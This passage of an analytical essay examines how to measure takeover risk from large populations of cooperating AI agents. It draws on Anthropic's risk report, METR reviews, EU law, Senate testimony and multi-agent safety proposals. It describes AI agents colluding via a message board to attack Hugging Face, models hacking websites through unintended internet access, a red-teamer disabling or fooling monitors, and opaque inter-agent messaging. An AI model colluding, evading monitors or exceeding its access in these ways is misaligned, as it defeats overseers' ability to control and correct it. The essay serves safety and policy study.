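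The third assumption is about access, which the scores for the three capabilities don't measure. Suppose a model's scores on TakeOverBench stay the same for a year. At the start, one instance drafts speeches for a minister. By the end, instances of the same model handle purchasing, payroll and communications in 40 ministries. The scenario has become much more plausible, even though the scores are unchanged. The scores can show that one obstacle to this kind of takeover is disappearing, but not how many others remain.

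### Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including one that only its own staff use. The chapter on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" examines whether a model might deliberately use its access inside an organisation to cause serious harm. Its eight pathways to such harm include sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training data of future models, copying itself out of the company, maintaining a rogue deployment inside it, and undermining decisions within major governments.

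The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Its central calculation is:

risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic applies this to known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, then adds up the results. The most important supporting claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight unnoticed. If that were false, several other claims would fail too. According to a cybersecurity blogger's guide, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

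In principle the total covers every copy of the models, because Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a single computation and adds up the harm from all computations. But neither the formula nor the eight main claims include the number of instances or how cooperation would change the harm. Cooperation appears indirectly, in pathways where a model helps its successors by leaving a back door in the code or altering their training data. Access gets more attention, since the safeguards include sealed-off environments, reviews of code changes and protection of the model's files.

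Anthropic expects that a model would have to attempt something harmful many times before it succeeded, that monitors would catch at least one attempt, and that staff would then step in. If monitors had a 5 per cent chance of catching each attempt, their chance of catching at least one in 60 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. A larger population of agents would make more attempts, which would help the defenders by raising the chance of catching at least one.

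Cooperation could reverse this. If an agent disabled the monitor after five attempts and the other 55 went unmonitored, the chance of detection would fall to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test of how hard it would be to disable the monitors. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion dates from before the July attack, and it depends on agents continuing to write down their plans where monitors can read them.

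Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. By his account, the company's AI had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to check its past records. The rate was about one incident in 47,000 runs. If every run carried that risk, a test of 1,000 runs would have had only a 2 per cent chance of including an incident. A company that tests a thousand copies and deploys a million should therefore expect to see some behaviours for the first time after deployment.

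He also rejects the claim that the eight pathways are sufficient, since answering eight objections that Anthropic came up with itself is weak evidence about any it missed. He thinks most of the harm that OpenAI's agents did was incidental to what they were trying to achieve, whereas Anthropic's chapter is about harm that an AI intends. He still agrees with several of its conclusions about present models and thinks Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing so much.

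### What outside reviewers could check

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers in this position can check a company's reasoning, but they can't independently count its agents, find out which systems those agents can enter, or test whether the agents cooperate.

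METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That threshold concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research, with a doubling as the benchmark. It comes closer to measuring a population than anything in the misalignment chapter, because the speed of research depends on all the copies together. If a thousand agents spent most of their time getting in each other's way, the measured speedup would be smaller. But the threshold covers only authorised work, and agents that speed up research might be much better or worse at acting against their owner.

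METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed each company as a whole. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, how the companies used them, and how well the companies monitored them. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

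This is much more useful for estimating takeover capability than a single score, because it separates starting a rogue deployment from enlarging, hiding and defending it, and takes account of the opposition. The July attack does not contradict it, since OpenAI was not yet investigating when its agents broke into Hugging Face. METR had also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. METR now thinks periodic assessments of whole companies are more promising than assessments of one model at its public release, but company assessments would still miss what agents from different companies might do together.

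### What European law requires

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to show companies how to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, and companies that sign it must always assess four risks. One is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition refers to "a model", in the singular.

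The chapter's list of possible sources of risk nevertheless includes several that matter for a population: a tendency to collude with other AI systems, interactions with those systems, access to tools and infrastructure, how easily use of the model can scale up, and the number of users. Companies should consider such factors when they identify risks. But the Code sets no minimum test for collusion and does not require a company to report how many instances it runs. The number of users is a poor substitute for the number of instances, because one user can run thousands of agents and a company's internal agents may have no outside users.

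Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to every company whose models qualify. The Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

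The Act is harder to apply to an AI population that stays inside its developer. It does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble also leaves out some models that a company uses only for its own internal processes. These exclusions matter because Cotra's path to takeover begins inside an AI company. Different rules might also apply to agents that took part in the same attack, since the July attackers ran on both an unreleased model and a released one.

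### What the US Senate heard

A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September 2026, prompted by the Hugging Face attack. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, a figure the company had withheld. If he is right, 12 per cent of them used the message board and 7 per cent took part in the attack. OpenAI's own phrase, "tens of thousands", implies a lower share of board users, such as 2 per cent if there were 60,000 agents.

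The most basic measure of how readily these agents colluded therefore varies sixfold, depending on a number that OpenAI has not published. In his written statement, Painter called it critical for policymakers to have reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Senator Andy Kim worried that companies may never report many incidents.

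Other witnesses described why the measurements may get harder. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, expects companies that automate their research to run swarms of at least 200,000 agents, hundreds of times more than the roughly one thousand in July. People would be like a company's board of directors, depending on AI-written explanations of what was going on.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, said AI systems had already been communicating in ways people can't clearly interpret for 12 months. He pointed to an OpenAI model that researchers had seen reasoning partly in something other than English. If agents' messages to one another became this hard to interpret, assessors could no longer find coalitions by reading them and would have to infer coordination from behaviour, as Riedl's method does.

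Much of the discussion was about who should pay for damage. Senator Josh Hawley favoured making developers liable, and the law professor Paul Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which does not require proof of intent or negligence, when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. A court would only have to establish what harm occurred and who was responsible, without estimating what a population of agents could do. This is an advantage while collective capability is so hard to measure. But courts award damages only after harm has occurred, and nobody could collect them after a successful takeover. Liability can reduce the risk of takeover only if the prospect of paying makes companies more careful beforehand.

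### Proposals to assess groups directly

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in one model. A rule that applies only when a single model passes a test would then never take effect. They propose monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and having agents operate in controlled markets, with identities tied to a responsible owner and circuit breakers that halt activity when something goes wrong. Assessors could study a population through the market's records, but the records would show less about agents that coordinate elsewhere, as OpenAI's did when they used a software service as a message board.

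Reid and colleagues are concerned with agents that cross organisational boundaries. One danger they list is that a population of agents acquires collective capabilities "that no individual agent possesses" and that none of the people or organisations the agents work for approved. Suppose one firm's agent can create supplier accounts and another's can approve payments of up to €10,000. Together they could pay a fictitious supplier, which neither could do alone. An assessor who tested each agent against its own permissions would find nothing wrong.

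Their framework distinguishes systems by how much common governance the agents share, which also indicates who could test for such joint capabilities:

| Setting | Who could test the group | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | It may not look, or may not publish what it finds |
| Several organisations share a platform with agreed rules | The platform's operator, if members agree | No member can inspect the others' agents |
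| Agents meet on the open internet | No one with authority over all of them | Owners may be unknown, and agents come and go |

The framework identifies the problem better than it solves it. Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the missing methods that their safeguards depend on, and they make no policy recommendations. But their work does help a regulator see where asking each company to test its own agents is no longer enough.

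### Cost, secrecy and the lack of a unit

Group tests would be expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent about $300 on computing to examine each run from the July attack, so examining a test with 1,000 agents would cost about $300,000 at the same rate. To measure what cooperation adds, an assessor would also need a version in which the agents cannot communicate. Doing both versions ten times would cost about $6 million, plus the cost of running the agents. That would test only one task and one mixture of models, and ten models can form 45 pairs.

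For a company like OpenAI, which has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, $6 million is roughly 0.01 per cent of that budget. The cost is a much stronger objection to asking universities, charities or small government institutes to do the work. Assessors could also examine only a sample of the runs, though they might miss rare behaviour.

Rivalry between firms is harder to overcome. A test of how agents from two companies behave together needs both companies' models, possibly including unreleased ones. It may also need the number of agents each company runs and what they can access, which would reveal a lot about its costs and the speed of its research. METR's Frontier Risk Report shows that four rivals will let the same outsider examine their internal models. Letting those models interact would require more trust, because each company would expose its model to a competitor's.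 The Commission's power to demand information could help obtain the agent counts, but it does not provide a neutral place to run the test.

There is also no agreed unit for the size of a population. Ten thousand instances running for one hour and 100 instances running for 100 hours both amount to 10,000 agent-hours, but the first group could attack many targets at once, while the second could carry out a longer plan. Counting accounts is also unreliable, since one agent on the German wiki could use several names.

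Comparisons avoid part of this problem. In the Shanghai fraud experiment, fraudsters who could cooperate had 2.4 times as many victims as those who could not, and that ratio has no unit. But the result applies only to one model in one small simulated network. A regulator could require companies to run such comparisons, but could not yet use the results to set a general limit on how many agents may safely work together.
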